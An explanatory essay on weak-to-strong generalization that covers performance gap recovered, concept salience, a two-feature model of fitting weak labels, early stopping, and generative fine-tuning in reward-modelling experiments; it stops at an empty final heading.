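# Raising the Salience of an Intended Concept Before Training on Weak Labels

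## Weak labels, recovered performance and what salience means

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, often with labels, to do a particular job. The labels usually come from a source the developers trust. In weak-to-strong training, the source (the weak supervisor) is less capable than the model that learns from it (the strong student), so some of the labels are wrong and developers cannot fully trust them. Researchers study this mainly as an analogy for a problem they expect later, when people will have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check.

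Suppose a developer wants a model that can tell which of two chat replies is better. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, to label the better reply in each pair. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model eight times the size, on those labels. The small model does better than chance but makes many mistakes, so the larger model could learn either which reply is better or which reply the small model would pick. The quality of the reply is the intended concept. The small model's way of judging (perhaps it favours long replies) is a competing feature, meaning any other property that fits the labels well enough for a model trained on them to learn it instead.

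The hope that the student will learn the intended concept rests on pretraining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the OpenAI paper that gave the problem its current form, argued that a strong pretrained model should already represent the tasks that matter. For instance, a model that can write complicated code should have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the labels only need to indicate which of the many concepts the student already represents is the intended one, rather than teach the task, and partly wrong labels may be good enough for that.

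Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for small two-layer networks. Their student model starts with a low-dimensional subspace that contains the right feature direction, and training on the weak model's outputs is enough to find the direction within it. The amount of training needed grows with the dimension of the subspace, not the much larger dimension of the input. But the proof assumes that pretraining has already found the right subspace, which is most of what someone optimistic about weak-to-strong generalization would want to establish.

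The worry is that training rewards the student for copying its supervisor. With unlimited data, a student that fits the supervisor's labels perfectly also reproduces its mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in many cases, where students agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so some of the agreement must have been on errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones did, though the training included no instruction to avoid them.

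Which errors pass from supervisor to student? Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact answer for a simple linear student, one that can only output combinations of a fixed set of features. Write *f* for the true function, *e* for the supervisor's error, and *P* for the projection onto whatever the student can represent. The student's mean squared error is then

‖*f* − *Pf*‖² + ‖*Pe*‖²

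The first term is the part of the truth that the student cannot represent, and the second is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. The rest of the supervisor's error does not add to the student's. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. A student that can represent the intended concept will therefore still inherit the supervisor's mistakes if it can represent those too. Large pretrained models represent a great many things, probably including many such mistakes. The student might still avoid them because real networks, unlike this idealised one, learn some of the features they can represent more easily than others.

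### The three-model experiment

Burns and colleagues used three models for each task. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half of the data, then kept its predictions on the other half as weak labels. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on these weak labels to get the strong student. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, and its accuracy gave the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do with good supervision. All the models were base models (pretrained only) from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

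One task was reward modelling, the chat-reply case above. A reward model predicts which reply a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train chat assistants. The weak model gives the two replies scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the weak label is σ(*s*₂ − *s*₁), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The student therefore trains on the probability that the second reply is preferred, such as 0.7, rather than on a simple choice between the two.

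The usual score for such experiments is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of comparisons right, the strong ceiling is 75%, and the student trained on weak labels reaches 61.5%. The student has gained 1.5 of a possible 15 points, so PGR is 0.10. PGR would be 0 if the student reproduced its supervisor perfectly, and 1 if it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. With a gap of only 15 points, one point of accuracy changes PGR by almost 0.07, so small differences in PGR may not be meaningful.

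In the 2023 experiments, naive fine-tuning (training on the weak labels with no other techniques) gave a positive PGR almost everywhere, but the size varied widely by task. Across 22 language benchmarks, PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. This was discouraging because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train assistants.

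Later work on open models is consistent with this. EleutherAI, a research group, trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B and found a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. On chat preferences, Wen and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same data in five days. But when the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and production data, the gain was within the noise.

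Another weakness of PGR is that it measures the student against its supervisor rather than against the student's own performance before training on weak labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports the numbers needed for both comparisons, as average accuracy over five multiple-choice benchmarks. The supervisors are the smallest models in the same two families.

| | Qwen3-14B | OLMo2-13B |
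|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 52.6% | 43.1% |
| Student before any training | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Student after weak labels | 86.0% | 74.7% |
| Student after correct labels | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| PGR | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Share of the student's own possible gain | 0.87 | 0.12 |

The OLMo student has a PGR of 0.83 but learned almost nothing from the weak labels. Its score comes almost entirely from already being better than its supervisor before training. This is a problem for anyone trying to raise a concept's salience before training on weak labels, because a step that merely makes the student better at the task from the start will also raise PGR. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid the problem by using the measure in the last row, which they call recovery.

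### What salience could mean

Burns and colleagues suggested that weak-to-strong training works when the task is already "salient" to the strong model. EleutherAI described the same idea in Bayesian terms. The weak labels fit the supervisor's heuristics better than they fit the truth, so they are stronger evidence for the heuristics, but the strong model starts with a higher prior on the truth. Salience here means how readily a pretrained model uses a concept when the data or the prompt is consistent with several.

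*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the training labels) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input), and studies how networks come to rely on a more available feature at the expense of a more predictive one. In the invented example, the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, so the intended concept, reply quality, matches about 60% of the weak labels, while the supervisor's own judgement matches all of them. Reply quality is therefore the less predictive feature. If the student still learns to track it, something like availability must have compensated for its lower predictivity.

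Availability is no easier to define than salience. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) gives an exact formula for predictivity, the fraction of examples on which the feature agrees with the label, but says availability is much harder to define. Simpler features are commonly thought to be more available, but researchers don't agree on what "simple" means. The 2023 paper listed a good definition of salience among its questions for future work. In practice, researchers use stand-ins.

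A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's frozen internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads. If the probe can separate right answers from wrong ones, the concept is easy to read from those activations. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on average, against 82% for fine-tuning on correct labels. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, it reached 78%, so the weak labels had made the intended concept easier to read.

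Probe accuracy also correlates with success in weak-to-strong training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained students from hundreds of intermediate pretraining checkpoints of two models with roughly 7 billion parameters each. Students from later checkpoints beat their supervisor, while those from the earliest did not. For one of the models, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' performance at comparing how harmless two replies are. This is good evidence that the student must already represent the concept. It is weaker evidence that probes measure salience, because the students were themselves linear probes, trained on frozen activations with weak labels, so the accuracy of the two kinds of probe should rise and fall together.

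A more serious problem is that a model may represent a feature without using it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, which is to remove the probe's direction and see whether the model's predictions change. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a more detailed version, in which removing the components that drove only the probe's score destroyed that score but barely changed what the models generated, while removing those that drove only the output changed the output every time and left the score almost unchanged.

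**Accuracy from prompts.** One can also prompt the model, with no examples (zero-shot) or a few worked ones (few-shot), and measure its accuracy. This tests whether the model uses the concept, not just whether the concept is present in it. In the 2023 experiments, both kinds of prompting did poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models, prompting with five correctly labeled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks.

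However, how salient a concept appears can depend heavily on how it is measured. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B judge whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, without using weak labels. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the model answered YES to every one, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its activations got about 90% right. Most of the information also reached the model's output scores, where the margin between YES and NO was generally larger for valid conclusions, but every margin favored YES. Adding four worked examples to the prompt shifted the margins and raised accuracy to 82%. Validity therefore has no salience in this model when judged by zero-shot accuracy, although the probe and the few-shot prompt make it look quite prominent.

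The third stand-in, the model's **choice between features**, comes closest to the definition. A researcher gives the model examples in which two features fit the labels equally well and sees which one it goes on to use. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) did this with GPT-3 models, using correctly labelled but ambiguous examples in the prompt. The models strongly favoured sentiment over shallow features such as punctuation. Instructions could shift the choice, though strong biases were hard to overcome.

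Probe accuracy can also fail to predict results of this kind. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) took small networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature well, and trained new classifiers on their representations to predict a label related to both. As the two features became more predictive, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. Decodability and feature use are still related, though. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks with several predictive features to choose from favoured the one that was easiest to decode before training. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites earlier work in which a feature's extractability after pretraining, together with the evidence in the fine-tuning data,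 predicted its influence on the model's decisions. A concept's decodability *relative to its rivals* seems more informative than its decodability alone.

But a test of choice needs a known rival, because the researcher has to build examples that distinguish the two features. This is easy when the rival is punctuation, but when it is a weak supervisor's pattern of errors, nobody may know what that pattern is. Probes have a similar limitation, because fitting one normally takes correct labels, which are missing here. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers a label-free measure that compares the internal representations of supervisor and student. The measure correlates strongly with the student's results and helps in choosing a supervisor for a given student. However, it cannot rank two concepts, because for the same inputs and pair of models it gives the same number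 whichever concept the labels were meant to convey.

### Raising it in advance

Developers can try three ways of making the intended concept more salient before training the student on weak labels. They can train the student further on relevant text, either unlabelled text from the task (generative fine-tuning) or documents that explain the desired behaviour (midtraining). They can describe the concept in a prompt. They can also steer the model by finding a direction in its activations along which the concept varies, then adding or removing that direction to change the model's behaviour.

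Researchers disagree about what a step to raise a concept's salience must include. Some think text from the task is enough, because it makes the relevant concepts prominent without anyone specifying them. Burns and colleagues tried this on reward modelling, with some success. Others think someone must specify the concept by naming it, explaining it or isolating its direction, since text from the task could just as well make a competing feature prominent.

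The third view is that the student learns the most prominent feature, regardless of what anyone intended. EleutherAI raised a version of this view in an experiment where a trained student relabelled the training data for a fresh copy of itself. They ran only two rounds, but suggested that after many rounds the student might converge on whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task. Burns and colleagues had a related worry about their own results. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, and when the weak supervisor is a person, what that person would say competes with the intended concept.

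## How a concept's prominence changes what weak labels teach

All three views assume that a student can learn different things from the same weak labels, depending on how prominent the intended concept already is. A model with two features shows how this could happen and when it would not.

### A student with two features

Suppose the supervisor is comparing two replies. Let *c* be the intended concept, here how much better the second reply is than the first, and let *e* be the supervisor's error pattern, perhaps how much longer the second reply is. Both vary from pair to pair with mean zero and variance one, and for now they are independent of each other. The weak label is

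*y* = *p*·*c* + *q*·*e*

where *p* and *q* are the amounts of concept and error in it. The student sees the two features scaled by *a* and *b*, and predicts the label with a weighted sum, *u*·(*ac*) + *v*·(*be*). The scales stand in for salience, since a feature with a large scale needs only a small weight to have a large effect on the prediction.

Training adjusts *u* and *v* to reduce the squared difference between prediction and label. Because *c* and *e* are independent with unit variance, the average loss (halved, to keep the algebra tidy) splits into two separate parts:

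½(*au* − *p*)² + ½(*bv* − *q*)²

Gradient descent in very small steps changes *u* at the rate −*a*(*au* − *p*). But the amount of the concept in the student's prediction is *au*, which changes *a* times as fast, at the rate −*a*²(*au* − *p*). If both weights start at zero, then at time *t* (the number of steps multiplied by the step size) the student has fitted these amounts:

concept: *p*(1 − exp(−*a*²*t*))

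error: *q*(1 − exp(−*b*²*t*))

If *b* = 1 and training stops at *t* = 1, a student with *a* = 1 has fitted 63% of the concept in the label and 63% of the error. With *a* = 2 and the same labels, it has fitted 98% of the concept but still only 63% of the error.

The step helps only if it raises the concept's prominence relative to that of the competing feature. If *a* and *b* both go from 1 to 2, the student fits 98% of each by *t* = 1, exactly as if it had trained four times as long at the old scales. This speeds up learning but doesn't change what the student learns first.

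Even then the advantage is temporary. As *t* grows, both exponentials vanish and the student ends up with *p* of the concept and *q* of the error, whatever the scales were. The table shows a student with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, trained on labels with equal amounts of concept and error (*p* = *q* = 1). It assumes that *c* and *e* are normally distributed and that the sign of *c* determines which reply is better. Under these assumptions, the supervisor picks the better reply 75% of the time, and a student trained on correct labels always picks it. Accuracy is ½ + arctan(*r*)/π, where *r* is the ratio of fitted concept to fitted error.

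| Time *t* | Concept fitted | Error fitted | Squared error | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 10% | 0.46 | 91% | 0.64 |
| 0.37 | 77% | 31% | 0.15 | 88% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 98% | 63% | 0.40 | 82% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 0.90 | 76% | 0.03 |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 75% | 0 |

With *a* = 1, the concept and the error are equally salient, so the student would fit both equally throughout training. Accuracy would stay at 75% and PGR at 0, and stopping early could not raise accuracy.

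Accuracy in the table falls from the start only because this student follows the exact average gradient. A real student learns from small, noisy batches and needs some time to get anything right. Squared error behaves more realistically because it also penalises fitting too little of the concept. For the more salient concept, it starts at 1, falls to 0.15 at *t* = 0.37, and then climbs back to the supervisor's level. With *a* = 1, the minimum is 0.50, at *t* = 0.69. Raising the concept's salience therefore improves the best available student, but training has to stop earlier to get it. A developer who raised *a* but kept the old stopping time would get a squared error of 0.25 instead of 0.15.

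The formula is a special case of a more general one for very wide two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer, which Oliveira and Paquette (2026) studied in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. The student fits a share 1 − exp(−*ψt*) of each component of the supervisor's function, where *ψ* measures how strongly the network's features express that component. In the two-feature model, *ψ* is *a*² for the concept and *b*² for the error.

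With more than two components, there may be no single good time to stop training. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the target has a large component that the student learns quickly and a small one that it learns slowly. By the time the student has learned the small one, it is already copying the supervisor's mistakes on the large one. Reply quality is probably a mixture like this, in which case making only its most obvious component more prominent would not solve the problem.

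Early stopping can also achieve only so much in such networks. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that the student's error cannot fall below the order of the square of the supervisor's error, even with pretrained or specially chosen fixed features. If the supervisor's error is a tenth of the size of the target, the student's is at least of the order of a hundredth. Oliveira and Paquette's version of the result suggests that this happens because a supervisor with limited capacity understates the target on average, and the student cannot learn more of the target than the labels contain.

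### When the advantage lasts

The student keeps its advantage if something other than time stops it from fitting the labels completely. Ridge regression does this by adding a penalty on large weights, ½*λ*(*u*² + *v*²), to the loss. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the shares that the student fits once training has finished:

concept: *a*²/(*a*² + *λ*)

error: *b*²/(*b*² + *λ*)

With *λ* = 1 and *b* = 1, raising *a* from 1 to 2 increases the concept's share from 50% to 80% and leaves the error's share at 50%. More training doesn't change these figures. The concept's advantage disappears only as *λ* approaches zero.

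Stopping training early and penalising large weights, as ridge regression does, are closely related. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that if gradient descent in very small steps stops at time *t* = 1/*λ*, its expected error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty *λ*. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that a ridge student's error can fall faster with scale than its supervisor's, which is not true of linear regression without the penalty.

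Limiting the number of weak labels can have a similar effect. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) gave supervisor and student the same linear model and training rule, with no penalty and no early stopping. The student still beat its supervisor when the number of weak labels fell within an intermediate range. It learned too little of the target with fewer labels and picked up the supervisor's noise with more. The paper also cites large distillation experiments in which extra teacher-labelled examples eventually removed a language model's advantage over its teacher. Collecting more weak labels could therefore undo some of the benefit of raising a concept's salience.

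### Overfitting to weak labels

Language models seem to pass through the stages in the table. Overfitting usually means memorising particular training examples, which tends to take several passes through the data. Burns and colleagues found that students much larger than their supervisors overfitted within a single epoch, before seeing any example twice. In reward modelling, these students' accuracy on correct labels often rose and then began to fall well before the epoch ended. Accuracy typically kept rising when supervisor and student were close in size. The large students were learning how the supervisor judged, which didn't require memorising examples.

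Burns and colleagues estimated how much PGR is lost by training past the best step of each run, which they found using correct test labels. PGR at the best step was about 5 percentage points higher than at the end of training on reward modelling, and about 15 points higher on the language tasks. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy evaluations tends to look better than it is.

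Stopping at the best step isn't a usable training method, because finding that step requires correct labels, which are missing by assumption. The obvious substitute is to hold out some of the weak labels and stop when accuracy on them peaks. On the language tasks, this still left PGR 10 points below its value at the best step. The two-feature model suggests that this is because the student scores higher on the held-out weak labels when it copies the supervisor's errors.

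Li and Cai proved a related result for linear students: without some correct labels, it is impossible to determine whether the student is better or worse than its supervisor, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Their example has two possible worlds with identical inputs, weak labels and trained students, but the student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other.

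It helps to encourage the student to disagree with the labels. Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradict the supervisor. For language tasks with a large gap between student and supervisor, this reduced the benefit of using correct labels rather than weak ones to decide when to stop training from 15 points to about 5.

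Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, also report significant overfitting to wrong labels in three series of language models on two mathematics benchmarks. The error bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Generalization and Calibration* (2025) similarly imply that a student should not train on weak labels for too long.

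On reward modelling, though, perfect early stopping would raise PGR only from about 10% to about 15%. In the two-feature model, early stopping does little for accuracy when concept and error are about equally salient. This may mean that reply quality was not much more salient to these students than the supervisor's way of judging it. If so, reward modelling is a good place to try raising a concept's salience. Generative fine-tuning did provide a benefit beyond that of early stopping.

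### What two features leave out

The scales *a* and *b* are fixed in the model, but the scales of real features change during training. Burns and colleagues could read the intended concept more easily from their students' activations after fine-tuning the students on weak labels, as if *a* had grown. *b* may change too, and it presumably depends on how easy the supervisor's errors are to imitate.

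The student in the model also starts from zero, whereas a pretrained student already favors some answers. Li and Cai's exact results cover linear students that start from zero and are trained with ridge regression or early stopping. A different starting point adds an offset that needs separate treatment, and their theory doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole network.

The least realistic assumption is probably that errors are independent of the concept. For example, better replies may often be longer. If *c* and *e* have correlation *ρ*, the student fits the error feature at the rate *b*²(*q* + *pρ*) at the start of training, instead of *b*²*q*. Even with perfect labels (*q* = 0), the student would at first rely partly on length, because length helps to predict the label.

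Correlation between the supervisor's errors and what the student has failed to fit can also help. Li and Cai allow for this correlation with a term in their formula for the student's error. If the supervisor's errors exaggerate the concept, they can partly make up for a student that has not yet learned enough of it.

### What theory proves about pretrained features

Three recent papers study how features form or sharpen during training, which the two-feature model cannot represent. None models a separate step to raise the intended concept's salience between pretraining and training on weak labels, but they do suggest where such a step might act.

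**Signal strength.** *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student with no pretraining. Each input contains noise and two signals, each of which is either easy or hard. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only easy signals, so it correctly labels almost every input that contains one and is at chance on the rest. The student is a nonlinear network that can use both kinds. It learns the hard signals from inputs that contain one of each, which the supervisor labels correctly using the easy signal.

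When data is scarce relative to the noise, the student eventually fits every weak label, including the wrong ones. Oh and colleagues proved that it still generalises well if *n*·*m*²·*s*⁴ is above a certain threshold, where *n* is the number of weak labels, *m* the share of inputs with both kinds of signal, and *s* the strength of the hard signal. Below a similar threshold, the student keeps making a substantial share of the supervisor's errors. If their assumptions still hold, doubling the strength of the hard signal would cut the number of weak labels needed by a factor of 16. But in this theory, signal strength is a property of the data that no training step changes.

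Oh and colleagues proved that, with abundant data, the student labels every training example correctly at an early point in training, even those the supervisor got wrong. In their simulations, accuracy often fell to about the supervisor's level or below if training continued, but they did not prove that this must happen. In a test on altered images of handwritten digits, the student's average gain over its supervisor was 2.4 points with 1,000 weak labels and 0.7 with 2,500. Accuracy varied by more than a point between runs, so this is only weak evidence of a decline.

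In Yao and colleagues' model, pretraining matters because it determines where the student starts. The correct answer depends on a single direction in the input space, and the supervisor uses a related but wrong direction. They represent pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which unlabelled data varies most. The student starts from that direction and then trains on weak labels.

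From a random start, the student learns almost nothing in the amount of training they consider, even with correct labels. But around the correct direction there is a region where the weak labels, despite their bias, pull the student towards the truth. Yao and colleagues proved that a student that starts inside this region very probably stays there. Its expected squared distance from the correct direction is at most about

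*κD*₀ + (1 − *κ*)*D*∞

where *κ* starts at 1 and shrinks with training, *D*₀ is the squared distance from the correct direction to the edge of the region, and *D*∞ is a floor that depends on the step size and the supervisor's bias. Their guaranteed region is tiny, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees wide on either side of the correct direction for the three networks they calculated, though in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees.

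The theorem guarantees that the student ends up closer to the truth than its supervisor only when the supervisor's direction lies outside the region. If it lies inside, the same mathematics shows that the supervisor's squared distance from the truth is at most half of *D*∞. The bound levels off at the floor, but in a long simulation, students with a good start overtook the supervisor and then slowly drifted back towards its level.

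To raise salience, a step would have to move the student's starting direction closer to the correct one. Unlabelled data does this only if the direction along which it varies most is close to the intended concept. Otherwise, more data gives the student a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

**Concentrated inputs.** Awano and Suzuki assume more about pretraining, namely that it has given the student a separate small subspace and group of neurons for each of several tasks. They also assume that almost all of the inputs the student trains on lie in the target task's subspace. Under these conditions, training on weak labels brings a constant fraction of that task's neurons close to the correct direction.

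How close they get depends on the weak model's errors and on the share of inputs from other tasks. The weak model's neurons must be nearly aligned with the correct direction, so the theorem does not cover a supervisor with a large, systematic error pattern that competes with the concept. The theorem also does not show that the student becomes better than its supervisor at the target task. The student's advantage comes from learning that task while keeping abilities the supervisor never had.

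Awano and Suzuki also proved that ordinary fine-tuning can destroy these other abilities, even with labels from the true target function. In a simulation with two related tasks, training on weak labels for 10,000 steps brought the well-initialised target neurons to an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction (1 is perfect), while the neurons for the other task barely moved. After 20 million steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the target neurons had still not converged, and the others had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction and were losing their original feature. The label type was not the only difference between the two methods. Ordinary fine-tuning also drew inputs from the whole space instead of mostly from the target subspace, and it did not use the nonlinear transformation that Awano and Suzuki applied to the weak model's outputs.

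They mention generative fine-tuning in a remark and don't analyse it as a separate training stage. They interpret it as concentrating the student's inputs on the target subspace, which would allow closer alignment with the intended direction. They add that it may also pull neurons for other tasks towards that subspace, weakening the guarantee that the student keeps its other abilities.

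## The view that unlabelled text from the task is enough

The simplest way to raise a concept's salience would be to train the student to predict the next token on more text from the task. Nobody would have to define the concept, label it or find its direction in the model's activations. This would be especially useful for a concept like reply quality, since people can often tell which of two replies is better without being able to write down a rule.

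The argument is that a model can predict the next token in a film review better if it tracks whether the reviewer liked the film, because that affects word choice throughout. Training on many reviews should therefore strengthen whatever part of the network tracks sentiment. The same could be true of chat replies. A reply that starts out confused will probably stay confused, so tracking quality should help a little with predicting the rest.

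In the two-feature model, extra text helps only if it raises the concept's scale *a* more than the error's scale *b*. There is some reason to expect this if the weak supervisor's mistakes don't follow any visible property of the replies. Writers of varying skill produced the replies, so the text reflects differences in quality, but the supervisor made its mistakes later, when it judged the replies, so they left no mark on the text. If the supervisor favours long replies, however, training on the text may well make length more prominent too, because the model also has to predict where each reply ends.

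### Earlier results with correct labels

Burns and colleagues took the idea from work on much smaller models. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) trained recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, to predict the next word of unlabelled documents before training them on labels. When the task was to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, this cut the error rate from 13.50% to 7.64% (elsewhere the paper gives 8.98%). Part of the gain probably came from easier optimisation, because networks that started from random weights were unstable on long documents. On one-sentence reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, next-word prediction raised the error rate slightly, from 20.3% to 21.7%. The lowest error rate there, 16.7%, came from a network first trained to compress and reproduce 7.9 million Amazon film reviews.

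The most striking precedent is the "sentiment neuron" reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). A recurrent network with 4,096 units was trained to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Classifiers fitted to its activations relied almost entirely on one unit. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Holding the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text produced positive or negative reviews. The network was therefore using sentiment in its own predictions, which a probe could not have shown. On another sentiment benchmark, about a dozen labelled examples were enough to match some systems trained on the full dataset.

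This is close to what weak-to-strong training needs, since the text makes the concept prominent and a few labels pick it out. But sentiment may be an unusually easy case. Radford and colleagues chose reviews because they wanted a model of sentiment, and reviews are mostly about whether somebody liked something. The same network was not noticeably better than other unsupervised methods at telling subjective sentences from objective ones. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, perhaps because product reviews rarely mention qualities such as hospitality or atmosphere.

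Burns and colleagues cite the sentiment neuron as a result about fine-tuning, but the network containing it was trained only on reviews. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how a little extra text affects a model already trained on much of the web.

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) started from a pretrained model, RoBERTa. They trained it further on unlabelled text by having it fill in masked words rather than predict the next word, and then fine-tuned it on correct labels for eight classification tasks. Further training on each task's own text (its training examples without the labels) improved the score on all eight.

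The task most like judging reply quality was predicting whether an Amazon review is helpful. A review expresses its author's sentiment but not its own helpfulness, just as a chat reply doesn't express its own quality. On this task, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 65.1 to 66.5 after training on a large collection of Amazon reviews, and to 68.5 after training on the task's own text. The 3.4-point gain from the task's own text is about as large as the standard deviation between runs of the original model, so it is encouraging but not very reliable.

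The amount of text matters too. In one test with 500 labelled sentences from medical abstracts, further training on those same sentences added half a point, while training on about 180,000 sentences from the same dataset added 4.1 points.

Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, found gains with much less text. Dubey trained BERT and GPT-2, two early transformer models, on 50 to 500 unlabelled examples and then on 50 or 100 correctly labelled ones. Average accuracy over 25 tasks rose by roughly 2 to 6 points, depending on the model and the amount of data. But when GPT-2 went through the unlabelled text twice instead of once, the average effect became negative. Dubey also raised the accuracy of a larger model, Mistral 7B, without any labels, but the concept was already named in its training text, which included instructions and the names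 of the possible answers.

All these gains were measured with correct labels or with no labels. They show that text from a task can make its concept easier to learn, but with weak labels the text must also help a student learn the concept more than the supervisor's errors. If the text raised *a* and *b* equally, a student with a few correct labels would still benefit, but one with weak labels would also learn the errors faster. Testing whether the text helps more with the concept than with the errors requires training on labels that contain errors.

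### The reward-modelling experiment

Burns and colleagues did this with the data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Each item contains a conversation and at least two candidate replies, with human judgements about which reply is better. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They paired each conversation with every one of its replies and fine-tuned the base model to predict the text. They ignored the human preferences, so the worst replies counted as much as the best.
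2. They replaced the model's output layer with one that gives each reply a single score.
3. They trained this model for one epoch on the weak supervisor's preference labels.
4. For the strong ceiling, they took another copy through the same generative fine-tuning and then trained it on the correct preferences.

The generative step raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Naive fine-tuning on this task usually gave about 10%, so the result is around 20 to 30%. Adding early stopping on correct labels brought it to roughly 30 to 40%, which is competitive with the results on language benchmarks and chess. A developer who has only weak labels can't use that early stopping, so only the 20 to 30% range is available to them.

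Perfect early stopping added about 5 points without the generative step and seems to have added closer to 10 with it. The two-feature model predicts something like this if the step raises the concept's relative salience, because the concept then has a larger lead for early stopping to preserve. But the figures are too rough for the difference to be strong evidence.

Developers may already be getting some of this benefit, because they usually build a reward model from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations of good replies. Burns and colleagues reused the comparison data for this fine-tuning instead of adding a new source of supervision. Their naive baseline had no such fine-tuning, so the improvement over ordinary practice could be smaller than the improvement over the baseline.

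### Why the ceiling has to change

The generative step also improves models that then train on correct preferences, as the earlier results would suggest. This changes the denominator of PGR. In the earlier example, with the supervisor at 60% and the ceiling at 75%, the student's 61.5% gave a PGR of 0.10. Suppose the extra step takes the student to 64.5% and the ceiling to 78%. Using the old ceiling gives

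PGR = (64.5 − 60) / (75 − 60) = 0.30

and using the new one gives

PGR = (64.5 − 60) / (78 − 60) = 0.25

Measuring PGR against the old ceiling exaggerates the improvement because the student has had the extra training and the model that set that ceiling hasn't. It can even show an improvement where there is none. If the student had reached only 61.8%, it would still have recovered a tenth of the gap to the new ceiling, but its PGR against the old ceiling would have risen to 0.12.

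In the example, we would expect the higher ceiling alone to produce 0.3 points of the student's 3-point gain. The other 2.7 points mean that the student is recovering more of what it could have learned from correct labels. Burns and colleagues' figure of 10 to 20 points already uses the adjusted ceiling, so it is better evidence for the view than a simple rise in accuracy would be.

Another asymmetry in the main experiment is that the student gets the extra text and the supervisor doesn't. The supervisor might be unfamiliar with chat transcripts, and a student that has just trained on transcripts might easily avoid some of its mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore ran a variant in which every model, including the supervisor, first went through generative fine-tuning. They report that PGR still improved, although they show the size of the improvement only in a graph. The gain therefore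 doesn't depend entirely on withholding the text from the supervisor.

The variant is harder to interpret on its own, because the extra step may also improve the supervisor's labels. But better labels alone probably wouldn't raise PGR much, since PGR on this task was low even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

### Did salience cause the gain?

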